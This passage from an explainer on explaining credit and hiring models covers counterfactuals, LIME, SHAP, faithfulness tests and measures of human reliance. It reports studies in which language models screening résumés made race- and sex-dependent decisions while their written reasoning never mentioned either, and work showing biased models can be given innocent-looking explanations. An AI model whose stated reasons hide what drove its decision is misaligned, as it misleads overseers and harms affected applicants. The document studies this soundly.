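where f is the model, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far x′ is from her real file x. The search starts from a random file and adjusts it step by step, increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, so repeating the search can give the applicant several options. To measure distance, the paper divides the change in each input by how much that input usually varies, and adds up the results. Otherwise a £1,000 change in income would count for a thousand times as much as one more missed payment. Adding up the changes without squaring them also favours answers that alter only a few inputs.

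This formula does not restrict the search to changes that a person could make. The paper's example is a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a badly chosen distance measure, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. For the Black students, it changed their race to white. The change of race is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because another counterfactual might change it.

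*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents an algorithm that looks only for changes a person could make to reverse a lender's decision. The lender marks some inputs as fixed, such as age, and others as able to change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The algorithm finds the easiest change, by a measure of difficulty that the lender chooses, or proves that no suitable change exists. It works only for linear models, which include many scorecards. In the paper's experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second per person.

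The applicant has already missed the payment, so this kind of search would suggest only that she reduce her debts. If the cut-off were 12%, it would find nothing she could do, because paying down her debts would still leave her at 14%. An unrestricted search would suggest changing both her debts and the missed payment.

Even if an applicant can make the recommended change, it may not get her the loan. Ustun and his co-authors assume that the model stays the same, but the lender may have replaced it by the time she has paid down her debts. A counterfactual also describes only the model's output, so following it might improve her score without making her any more likely to repay.

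### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced it, start by making altered copies of the case and running the complicated model on each. They then fit a simple model to the results, usually a linear one, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

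Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the complicated model, π(z) is the weight of copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

If LIME either keeps each of the applicant's two facts or replaces it with a typical value, there are only four possible copies, with risks of 26%, 14%, 16% and 10%. No linear model fits all four exactly, because the facts interact, so the answer depends on which copies matter most. Suppose the original has a weight of 1 and each replaced fact multiplies a copy's weight by w. A small w makes the neighbourhood narrow. Ignoring the complexity penalty, the coefficients are:

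| Neighbourhood | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (w = 1) | 9 points | 7 points |
| Medium (w = ½) | 10 points | 8 points |
| Very narrow (w close to 0) | 12 points | 10 points |

The narrow neighbourhood gives the effect of changing only one fact, which is useful to the applicant. The wide one averages over cases with and without the other fact. With two facts, the wide neighbourhood gives the Shapley values, but with more it generally would not. The fitted model also gives her a risk of 24.5% rather than 26%. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make this kind of fit reproduce Shapley values exactly, and called the method Kernel SHAP.

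According to Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the standard LIME software for tables divides each input into four ranges containing equal numbers of people and records only whether a copy falls into the same range as the original. Two applicants in all the same ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation, while someone just across a boundary can get a completely different one. The software also draws each input independently, so it may create a copy with a tiny income and a huge mortgage.

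Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the real ones when the complicated model is actually linear, and that inputs that a model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from random variation. But they also found that LIME can give misleading explanations of tree-based models, which lenders often use, and that an input's coefficient can become zero at certain neighbourhood widths. *s-LIME* (2022) gives an example using a random forest trained on wine data. Changing the width drastically changed the explanation of a single prediction, and at a very small width every coefficient was zero.

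There is no obvious way to choose the right width. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider neighbourhoods gave explanations that were more consistent across runs with new random copies but matched the complicated model less closely. A lender that uses LIME should at least try several widths, and be wary if the main reason for a refusal changes between them.

### Baselines and correlated inputs

The calculations so far assume that the lender can work out what the model would estimate without a particular fact. Most models can't run with a blank input, so the software has to fill it in. The simplest approach is to use a baseline, a fixed set of substitute values.

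The choice of baseline can change the explanation. If the lender compared the applicant only with people who had also missed a payment recently, the starting point would be 14% instead of 10%. Her debt ratio would get all 12 of the remaining points and the missed payment would get none. The way the data are coded can matter too. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that includes a person's sex and uses zero as the baseline. If the data represent men by 0, being male has an attribution of zero, but if they represent men by 1, the attribution is −10, although the predictions are identical. Using the average as the baseline removes this problem, but no real person has the average value of a yes-or-no input.

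Counterfactuals depend on substitute values too. In the LendingClub study, one refused applicant had asked for $28,000, which was $16,122 more than average, and reducing the loan to the average would have led to approval. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced the average with the value they would expect for an otherwise similar applicant who was approved. By this comparison, the loan was only $123 larger than expected but the applicant's income was $32,568 lower, and low income became the only explanation. The researchers suggest that the average may be adequate for a manager who wants to know why the system refused an application, but that an applicant who hopes to get a loan next time needs a comparison with similar applicants who were approved.

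Explanation methods commonly average over many substitute values instead of using one, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares several versions of this approach. The marginal version draws values for the unknown inputs from all applicants. The conditional version draws them from applicants who resemble this one on the known inputs. The two versions agree if the inputs are unrelated, but financial inputs are usually related.

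Suppose the applicant's file also contains her monthly debt repayments, which the model does not use but which always rise and fall with her debt ratio, and that neither is related to missed payments. The marginal version gives the repayments no points and leaves the other attributions at 9 and 7. In the conditional version, the repayments reveal the debt ratio, so whichever of the two comes first receives the points and the other receives none. Averaging over the six possible orders gives 4 points to the debt ratio, 4 to the repayments and 8 to the missed payment. The missed payment now ranks first, and the lender has attributed part of the score to an input that the model never used.

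Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They also used LendingClub data, and tested what would happen if applicants reset their inputs to the average, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This was almost inevitable, because they were explaining a logistic regression, where an input's marginal attribution is exactly the change that resetting it would produce. But the test illustrates why a refused applicant should want the marginal version.

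The conditional version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. The same researchers simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking picked out more of the 40. The conditional version can also help a lender look for proxy features. If a model never sees applicants' sex but this version still gives sex a large attribution, the permitted inputs probably carry that information, though the researchers note that simpler correlation checks could also find this.

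The marginal version runs the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with enormous debts and no repayments. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be meaningless. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the rules of probability, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. The marginal version still seems preferable for explaining a refusal, because the lender should not give an applicant a reason that the model did not use.

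### The cost of computing an explanation

An exact Shapley value requires an estimate for every possible subset of the inputs. Each input is either in a subset or not, so M inputs have 2^M subsets. Two inputs have four subsets, so the applicant's attributions took only four estimates. The FICO competition data have 23 inputs, and so about 8.4 million subsets. A computer that could score 1,000 files a second would need more than two hours to explain one applicant, and with 30 inputs it would need 12 days. These times assume a single baseline, and averaging over 100 substitute applicants would take 100 times as long. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at 20 to 25 inputs.

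Sampling some of the possible orders instead of using all of them can save time. With 23 inputs and a single baseline, each order requires 24 estimates, so 1,000 orders would take 24 seconds on the same computer. The result is approximate and varies slightly each time, which could matter if two reasons for a refusal are nearly tied. Kernel SHAP estimates all the attributions together, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling to reach similar accuracy.

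A lender can reduce the computation much further if it knows what kind of model it has. In a linear model, the marginal attribution of an input is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. On a scorecard, the attribution is the applicant's points for a characteristic minus the average applicant's points for it. For forests and boosted trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced an algorithm that calculates exact Shapley values in polynomial time, so the computation no longer doubles with each additional input. A tree has a limited number of splits, which lets the algorithm process together all the subsets of inputs that lead to the same result. The attributions are exact only for the chosen way of filling in missing inputs, and a lender could still choose an unsuitable one.

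The conditional version takes more computation because the software also has to estimate, for each subset it uses, which values of the unknown inputs are likely given the known ones. The 2026 paper uses tabular foundation models for this step.

LIME avoids the subsets. Ribeiro and his co-authors used 5,000 altered copies to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image classifier took them about ten minutes per picture. Three seconds is fast enough for a loan officer, but probably too slow for a bank that has to approve or block a card payment while the customer waits at the till.

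### Explanations written by language models

Loan officers and applicants may find a list of attributions hard to use. Evite and colleagues reported in 2025 that financial institutions were experimenting with language models (systems that generate text) to turn SHAP values, rules and policies into prose for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. Some of these systems first look up relevant passages in the bank's documents. The report is based on a literature review and does not establish how many banks use such systems or how well they work.

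In this arrangement, another method calculates the explanation and the language model only writes it up, so the lender can check the text against the numbers. "Your debt ratio added 9 points to your estimated risk and your missed payment added 7" would be accurate for the applicant. "Reducing your debts to a typical level would lower your risk by 9 points" sounds just as reasonable but is false, because her risk would fall by 12. A language model could also add a claim that the numbers do not support, such as that she missed the payment because of her debts. Looking up the bank's policies might help it state the 20% cut-off correctly, but would not prevent either mistake. If the attributions themselves are misleading, clear prose will make them more persuasive.

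A language model can also read an application, recommend a decision and give its own reasons. Arya and colleagues call models that generate their own explanations "self-explaining", but note that such models are not necessarily interpretable and that their explanations may contain words that were not in the input. For example, a model might recommend refusing the applicant because of "financial instability", which is not an entry in her file. The loan officer would have to guess whether this meant her debts, the missed payment or something else.

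When a language model writes the reasons for a decision itself, the lender has no separately calculated attributions to check them against. The model writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next. If it recommends a refusal and then explains it, it produces reasons that fit both the file and the recommendation, whether or not they describe what led to the recommendation. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence what it recommends, but so can anything else in the file. On the loan officer's screen, these explanations may look the same as ones based on calculated attributions, so the lender should tell the officer which kind he is reading and show any attributions beside the text.

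## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A lender can check its predictions by waiting to see who repays, but it has no such check for explanations. If a feature attribution assigns 9 of the applicant's 16 extra points of risk to her debt ratio and 7 to her missed payment, the lender has no correct figures to compare these with. Researchers therefore test explanation methods indirectly. Each of the common tests can pass a false explanation or fail a true one, so a good result is evidence only for a particular use of a method.

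Many researchers have not tested their explanation methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with hand-picked examples, and one in five included a user study.

A hand-picked example can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful. Suppose an explanation gives the applicant's postcode as the main reason for a refusal. The explanation may be wrong, or the model may rely on postcodes, in which case a reader who dismisses the explanation as unreasonable is ignoring an accurate description of a bad model. Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness" and list it among 12 properties to evaluate separately. Others include completeness, which is how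 much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, and compactness, which is how short it is. These two conflict, since an explanation that gives only one reason is compact but leaves out the rest.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality. It also cites several studies that found many of the popular measures unreliable.

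### True of the model or true of the world

The question of which inputs mattered can be about the model or about the world, as with the two versions of Shapley values. An input can strongly affect the model's output and yet have no relation to the actual outcome.

For example, suppose a lender records how much money each applicant has in the bank on the day she applies. Part of the balance reflects how well she manages money, which predicts repayment. The rest is left over from her last salary, which depends only on how recently she was paid and predicts nothing. Let y be the useful part and n the leftover salary. The lender knows the balance, x₁ = y + n, and can work out the leftover salary from her payday, so x₂ = n. The perfect rule is

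x₁ − x₂ = (y + n) − n = y.

An applicant with £900, of which £600 is leftover salary, is as good a risk as one with £500, of which £200 is leftover salary, because each has £300 besides the leftover salary. The rule gives leftover salary as much weight as the total, although leftover salary on its own would not help the lender predict who will repay.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that the model relied on the patient's sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the chance of having the disease.

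An explanation must include the leftover salary to be true of the lender's model, but including it could mislead someone who wants to know why people default. Interpretable models have the same problem. The rule x₁ − x₂ is short, but a loan officer reading it might still think that people who have just been paid are worse borrowers. Wilming and colleagues therefore reject the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

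An explanation that is true of the model can still score badly on a test. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels, and trained linear models to sort the images into two classes. Only pixels on the left differed between the classes. A distracting pattern covered the upper left and upper right corners, so a model could use the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left. The researchers counted any highlighted pixel on the right as a mistake. LIME had an AUC of only about 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5, and SHAP did moderately well. Methods based on how each pixel varied with the model's output came close to a perfect score. But the pixels on the right could help the models sort the images, so LIME may have described the models accurately. A lender that chose its explanation method by this test could hide from applicants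 an input that changed their scores.

### Removing inputs

A simple test of faithfulness is to replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's output changes. Giving the applicant a typical debt ratio lowers her predicted risk by 12 points, and removing the missed payment lowers it by 10, so the explanation's ranking passes this test.

The test needs substitute values, so it has the same weakness as marginal Shapley values. The output may change because the altered file is strange rather than because the input was important. The test can also be circular, like the LendingClub test that favoured marginal Shapley values.

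Removing one input at a time can miss the effect of inputs that duplicate each other. If a model refuses any applicant flagged by either of two credit agencies, and both have flagged this applicant, removing one flag doesn't change the decision. Each flag would seem irrelevant, although together they caused the refusal.

Remove and Retrain deletes the top-ranked inputs from the data and trains a new model without them, which avoids testing a model on files unlike those it was trained on. If the new model is much less accurate, the inputs were important. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people often use post hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, and so cannot retrain it. A lender that can retrain its model still learns only about the new model. If monthly repayments rise and fall with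 the debt ratio, a model trained without the debt ratio could use repayments instead and be just as accurate, even though the original model relied entirely on the debt ratio.

### Randomising the model

Researchers can also break a model to see whether its explanations change. With a neural network, they replace its learned weights with random numbers and then explain the same case again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

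This test matters most for images. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and colleagues on maps highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly determined the prediction. Some of these maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted is likely to find it a convincing reason for the answer "bird".

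Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model. A method that reversed every attribution, so that high debts appeared to lower the applicant's risk, would still pass, because its explanations would also change when the model was randomised. Boosted trees have no network weights to randomise, but a lender could train new trees on data with the outcomes shuffled among borrowers. If the explanation for the applicant's score stayed the same, the lender should not trust the method.

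### Synthetic data with known answers

With invented data, researchers can try to write the answer key themselves. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, made up 54 loan applicants with three inputs, each with four levels: job history (j, from 2 to 5), credit score (c, from 0 to 3) and debt ratio (d, from 0 to 3). The lender approved an applicant who had a job if

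8(j − 2)² + 3c³ − d⁴ + 4 ≥ 32.

For instance, an applicant with a long job history (j = 5) and a fairly poor credit score (c = 1) gets 63 points and a loan if d is 2, but −2 points and a refusal if d is 3. Amiri and colleagues trained neural networks that classified all 54 applicants correctly, and compared LIME's explanations of the networks with explanations they derived from the formula.

The formula can only partly check an explanation of the network because it describes the data, not the network. A network can agree with the formula on all 54 applicants and still behave differently on the altered copies that LIME creates. Amiri and colleagues also used LIME's final steps to turn the formula into the explanations they treated as correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that this makes the test specific to LIME and assumes LIME is right.

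Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead took their answer key from the trained model. Their data had three inputs, which ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the outcome was positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

Researchers trained a neural network on about 4 million examples, then lowered one input at a time by a single step and recorded how much the network's output changed. They used that change as the input's correct importance. Each altered example was still valid, so the test avoided substitute values and unrealistic cases.

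They did something similar with silhouettes of computer-generated birds, removing a part such as the wings. Their training images included birds with missing parts, so such images were not new to the model. They also turned the birds' outlines into time series, which are sequences of measurements.

The table gives the results for nine methods, counting the two versions of T-SHAP separately. The score is the share of importance on which the explanation and the answer key overlap. If the correct shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and an explanation gives 40%, 40% and 20%, the overlap is 40 + 30 + 10 = 80%, or 0.8.

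| Method | Three-input table | Bird silhouettes | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | – |
| LORE | 0.78 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RISE | – | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | – | 0.39 and 0.42 |

The Gradient method scores best in the table, but the test is almost the same calculation as the method itself. The method measures how steeply the output changes at the applicant's own values, and the test compares each explanation with the effect of changing an input by one hundredth of its range. Kernel SHAP compares the applicant's values with a baseline that may be far from them. Its lower score shows that its attributions are a poor guide to the effect of a small change, but not that they are wrong.

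The ranking of methods also depends on the score used. On the silhouettes, LIME came last by overlap but first by a version of AUC, with 0.93, while the Gradient method scored 0.50, no better than guessing. LIME worked with whole regions of the picture, which helped it separate the bird from the background but not identify which part of the bird mattered. A lender could use this kind of test on its own model, but it would first have to decide what the explanation is for, then write an answer key for that purpose.

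### Stability and agreement

Two applicants with nearly identical files and scores should usually get similar explanations. A lender can test this by changing an applicant's income by £1 and explaining her score again. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work that found LIME and SHAP explanations inconsistent and unstable. An applicant could fairly complain if the main reason for her refusal changed every time the lender ran the software.

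However, an explanation can be perfectly stable but useless, as it would be if a program attributed every refusal to high debts. Explanations that differ sharply between similar applicants can also be faithful to the model. If a decision tree treats people differently above and below a debt ratio of 40%, two applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% should get different explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions that vary smoothly between applicants can lead to bad advice for people close to the cut-off, where the right advice may change abruptly.

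Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 22 said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about whether the methods listed the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the score.

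The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. The researchers applied such measures to six explanation methods, using four data sets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed.

Two explanations can both describe a model correctly and still rank its inputs differently. Suppose a linear model adds 5 points of risk for each missed payment and 0.2 points for each percentage point of debt ratio. An applicant has one more missed payment than average and a debt ratio 40 points above average. Her SHAP values are 5 for the missed payment and 8 for the debt ratio, so debt ranks first. A method that reports coefficients, as LIME does, would rank the missed payment first, because its coefficient is 5 and the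 debt ratio's is 0.2. For the top two inputs, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

Agreement between two explanations does not show that they are right, since methods that use the same unsuitable baseline can make the same mistake. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This judges how plausible the explanations are, which does not help to establish which one is true.

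In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This would spare a loan officer from seeing contradictory reasons, but it changes the model and does not show which method explained the original model correctly. A lender would do better to decide what it needs to know and choose a method suited to that question.

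### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, attributions such as SHAP values cannot support the common assumption that paying off some debt will lower the risk if debt has a large positive attribution. The table below shows two models that use only the debt ratio.

| Debt ratio | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
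| 45% | 23% | 29% |
| 50% (applicant) | 26% | 26% |
| 55% | 29% | 23% |

Both models give the debt ratio an attribution of 16 points, the difference between the applicant's risk and the baseline. Reducing her debt ratio to 45% would lower her risk by 3 points in model A but raise it by 3 points in model B. Nobody could tell from the attribution which model the lender was using.

The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The proof keeps the model the same in the area around the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. This requires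 a baseline that includes cases outside that area and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, as most neural networks are.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on any rule for reading attributions. Suppose the reader wants to know whether more debt would raise or lower the risk. Sensitivity is her chance of being right in the worst case where it would raise the risk, and specificity is her chance in the worst case where it would lower it. The theorem says that

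sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case an attribution is no better than a coin.

Real models may be less difficult than the worst case. For example, a lender can require that estimated risk never falls as debt rises, which would rule out model B. But the lender would then know the direction of debt's effect from its own requirement and would not need the attribution to find it.

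Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approvals. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

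These experiments are less damaging to SHAP than they first appear. To test direction, the researchers took a higher attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. That reading fails even for a linear model, because someone with unusually low debts gets a negative attribution for them although more debt would raise her risk. A careful reader would also check whether her debts were above or below average. Bilodeau and colleagues say that other researchers have used attributions in the way they tested, so the experiments are a fair warning against a common practice, while the theorem applies to careful readers as well.

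Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model again. To find out whether a debt ratio of 45% would lower an applicant's risk score, the lender can enter 45% and look at the new score. Checking whether an input has any effect near its current value takes more runs. If each randomly chosen value has a 10% chance of revealing an effect, 22 tries will find it about 90% of the time. This guarantee requires a limit on how quickly the output can change, because otherwise the effect could be confined to a tiny range of values. For ten inputs together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a modest effect more than 90% of the time. That would take 20 seconds on a computer that scores 1,000 files a second.

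The theorem is therefore another reason to give refused applicants counterfactuals when they ask what to change. Counterfactuals also come from rerunning the model.

### Biased models with innocent explanations

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the person who reads the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys research showing that someone can build a discriminatory model whose SHAP or LIME explanations look innocent. This is possible because these methods summarise how a model responds to altered files, which may differ from how it treats real applicants. An explanation that gives race no weight therefore doesn't prove that race had no effect.

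Popoola and Sheppard claim that post hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They argue that observed data cannot establish this without assumptions about causes, but they only sketch the proof. Whether or not this claim holds in general, a lender should not use explanations as its only check for discrimination.

An auditor can test a model's decisions without relying on its explanation, either by comparing approval rates across groups of real applicants or by changing an applicant's recorded sex and running the model again. The second check would miss discrimination through a proxy for sex.

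Popoola and Sheppard also describe their own methods for training models to give similar explanations across groups. These methods deal with bias earlier, but unless the explanations are faithful, meeting this requirement doesn't show that a model is fair.

### Reasons written by language models

When a language model recommends a decision and writes its own reasons, a firm can test whether those reasons are faithful by changing one fact in the file, then checking whether the recommendation changes and whether the reasons mention that fact. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest a different race or sex, and asked several language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

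With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name, location and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%. All the differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from one employer's description had little effect.

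Karvonen and Marks then looked at the reasons three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) gave in conditions where interview rates had differed. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or sex.

Earlier work had suggested that models trained to reason at length explain their decisions more faithfully, so the researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its reasoning visible. Its interview rates were 10–11% higher for Black candidates and for women. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the race or sex suggested by the file changed, and the reasoning never mentioned either. Some of these changes may have been random, if the model does not always give the same answer to the same file, but random variation would not consistently favour the same groups.

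A hiring manager who read one of these explanations could not have noticed the problem from the explanation alone. The reasons could all be true of the candidate, who might lack experience the job required. The manager would also have needed to see the result for the other version of the résumé, where the same gap did not prevent an interview.

Removing names would not be enough either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, some models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige, but a correction designed to remove the influence of race also reduced this difference.

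Asking for reasons sometimes changed the decisions. With one employer's details in the prompt, three models showed racial differences of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable difference when they reasoned first. The difference returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on difficult problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé may be easy enough that a model can produce sensible reasons that have little to do with its decision.

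The experiments left out detailed job descriptions, which employers would normally include, and compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. An employer would have to repeat the test on the model it uses, with its own prompts, because small changes to the prompt made the differences appear or disappear.

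Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside four models. Using separate, invented data, they found patterns in the models' internal calculations that distinguished race and sex, and shifted those patterns to a neutral midpoint while the models ran. Differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually lacks the access to internal calculations that this correction requires, but it can still swap the names on a few hundred files and compare the recommendations.

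## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who decides

A loan officer can read and understand a faithful explanation and still make the decision he would have made without it. Experiments suggest that this is common. People usually decide better with a model's advice than without it, and they often rate a system more highly when it comes with explanations, but few experiments show that adding an explanation to the advice improves decisions further.

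### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, which Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) summarise in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Functionally grounded evaluation, such as a test of faithfulness, involves no users. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, and in application-grounded evaluation, experts do the task they do at work. Most user studies use simplified tasks because experts' time is expensive and firms rarely let researchers experiment on live decisions.

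In one common simplified task, participants read a case and an explanation and then predict the model's output. A loan officer never has to do this, because the score is on his screen. He could learn to predict that the model will penalise a missed payment without getting any better at noticing that an applicant's employer had paid her late. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's success at predicting the model nor their ratings of the explanations showed how well the explanations would help with a real decision.

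Ratings of trust are also a poor measure because an explanation can make the officer trust every recommendation more, which helps him when the model is right and harms him when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. An officer might distrust a model and follow it anyway because he has three minutes per file.

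### Measuring reliance

Two rates are enough to describe appropriate reliance: the share of correct recommendations a person follows and the share of wrong ones they override. For example, if a model makes 100 recommendations on loan applications and 80 are correct, the first rate is the share of those 80 that the person follows, and the second is the share of the other 20 that they override.

| Loan officer | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
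|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Overrides a few at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Overrides a few selectively | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| Overrides selectively and more often | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88 |

The first and third officers make the same number of correct decisions, but only the third ever catches a mistake. An experiment that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

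These rates count the officer as following a recommendation even if he would have made the same decision without it. To find out whether the recommendation changed the decision, researchers often ask people to decide first, then show them the recommendation and let them change their minds. They can then count how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right resisted wrong advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. Its drawback is that loan officers do not normally write down a decision before looking at the score, and doing so may make them less likely to anchor on it.

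Chance makes both rates harder to interpret. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. If researchers judge reliance by the outcome, following the model was appropriate in only one case, although nobody could have told the two apart. Judging by outcomes also makes most refusals at the opening applicant's 26% risk look like mistakes. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the model in cases where it is likely to do better than they would. This standard is fairer, but it requires an estimate of how accurate the person and the model each are on each kind of case.

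Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use such estimates in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* to distinguish the mistake of following the model too often or too seldom from the mistake of following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an officer and a model disagree about 100 applications, and exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right about 45 of the 50 applicants with long credit histories, but only 15 of the 50 with short ones. The best policy is to follow the model on long histories and the officer on short ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions.

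The officer instead follows the model in 70 cases, regardless of credit history, and gets 54 right. If he had followed it just as often but chosen the cases well, he would have got 72 right. Of the 26 correct decisions he missed, he missed 8 because he followed the model too often and 18 because he didn't distinguish good advice from bad. If a manager told him to follow it only half the time, he would get only 50 right. To improve his decisions, an explanation would have to help him choose which advice to follow.

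Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation would not help a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows how reliable the model is for every kind of case, because the explanation is derived from the case and the model's output, which he already has. A real loan officer lacks this knowledge and may overlook things in the file, so an explanation could still help him.

### HR managers and a ranking of job applicants

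Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested whether explanations helped 410 human resources managers in Germany understand a screen that ranked job applicants. They modelled the screen on a real product's advertising, which gave no explanation for why the top candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below. Each manager first assessed a plain version of the screen, then a version with one of three randomly assigned explanations: a list of important features, a counterfactual, or a summary of the ranking criteria.

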